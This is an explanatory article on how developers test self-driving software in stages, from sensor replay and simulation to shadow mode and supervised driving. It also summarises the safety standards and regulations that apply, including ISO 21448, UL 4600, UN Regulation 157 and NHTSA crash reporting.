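A developer can find many faults before software controls a car near the public, most cheaply by replaying recorded sensor data through the new version. Uber's cars regularly met people crossing between junctions, so replaying those encounters could have revealed that the software kept changing its classification of them and resetting their predicted paths. Replay is an open-loop test, though, so it can't show where the new software would have taken the car.

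Simulation closes that loop and lets testers repeat an encounter with different speeds, positions and lighting. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they then connect the car's actual computer to the simulated world, which can expose delays that don't appear on a fast workstation. A closed track adds real sensors, tyres and brakes, with a dummy instead of a pedestrian. A track has room for only a few scenarios, so it makes sense to use it for those that matter most or that the simulator handles badly.

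Next, the software can run on public roads without controlling the car, which is often called shadow mode. A person drives normally while the software receives the live sensor data and records what it would have done. This adds little danger as long as the equipment doesn't distract the driver, and it collects both exposure data and difficult cases from real traffic. When the software's choice differs from the driver's, someone still has to decide which was better, just as with two disagreeing networks. Like replay, shadow mode is an open-loop test.

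Supervised driving adds the risk that the operator misses a failure. Suppose the software would harm someone once every 100,000 miles if nobody intervened, or ten times in a million miles. An operator who prevents 99% of these cases would reduce the expected number to 0.1. An operator who is just as good when attentive, but looks away 34% of the time and prevents nothing while doing so, would leave about 3.5. The calculation assumes that failures are equally likely whether or not the operator is watching, but it shows why a developer should measure attention instead of just requiring it. Lower speeds also help, because a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph.

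Developers also learn from the failures that operators prevent. They can simulate what the car would have done if nobody had taken over and check whether it would have hit anything. A count of takeovers is less useful, since a cautious operator will intervene more often than a careless one with the same software.

The operator should leave the car only after the earlier stages are complete, and at first only on a small set of roads, in good weather and with few vehicles. The company should decide beforehand which events will stop the service or shrink its area, because the pressure to continue is greater once customers depend on it. The company also needs a way to stop the cars safely and get help to them. Each major software change should go through the earlier stages again, and every failure on the road should become a replay and simulation test for later versions.

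### What standards and regulators require

Liao and colleagues found that people who test driving systems want more comprehensive testing criteria. Existing standards specify what kinds of evidence developers should gather but mostly leave the choice of tests to them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera and network fail to recognise a pedestrian in glare. Developers who follow the standard identify the conditions that can trigger such failures, test known dangerous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. Generated road images could help with that search, though the standard doesn't require them.

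ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, check that their data represent the conditions of use, and use their test results to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is built around a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't set a pass mark for the whole vehicle. To support the claim that a car detects pedestrians in low sun, a developer might offer closed-loop failure rates, track tests and exposure data. A DeepXplore run could show that the developer looked for weaknesses, and repairing a fault would provide useful evidence, but the number of generated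 failures wouldn't support a claim about risk.

None of these three standards requires gradient-generated corner cases or a minimum neuron-coverage score. Leaving out a minimum score is sensible because coverage is only weakly related to faults.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, applies in the countries that have adopted it to cars that keep their lane automatically. It requires tests of the complete vehicle, including how it reacts to obstacles and to cars cutting in, and these tests do not assess a network's internal activations. The broader UN rules on automated driving, which negotiators drafted for adoption in 2026, combine a safety case and an audit of the company with track tests, road tests and monitoring after release.

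US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without government approval before sale. In 2019, the NTSB found that NHTSA had no standards for automated driving systems and that its safety self-assessments were voluntary, as they still were in 2025. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. The reports help it find defects in vehicles already on the road, but the requirement doesn't include any perception test beforehand. Some states go further, including California, which requires permits for testing and for driverless service. Its DMV used that authority to take Waymo's cars off the freeways.
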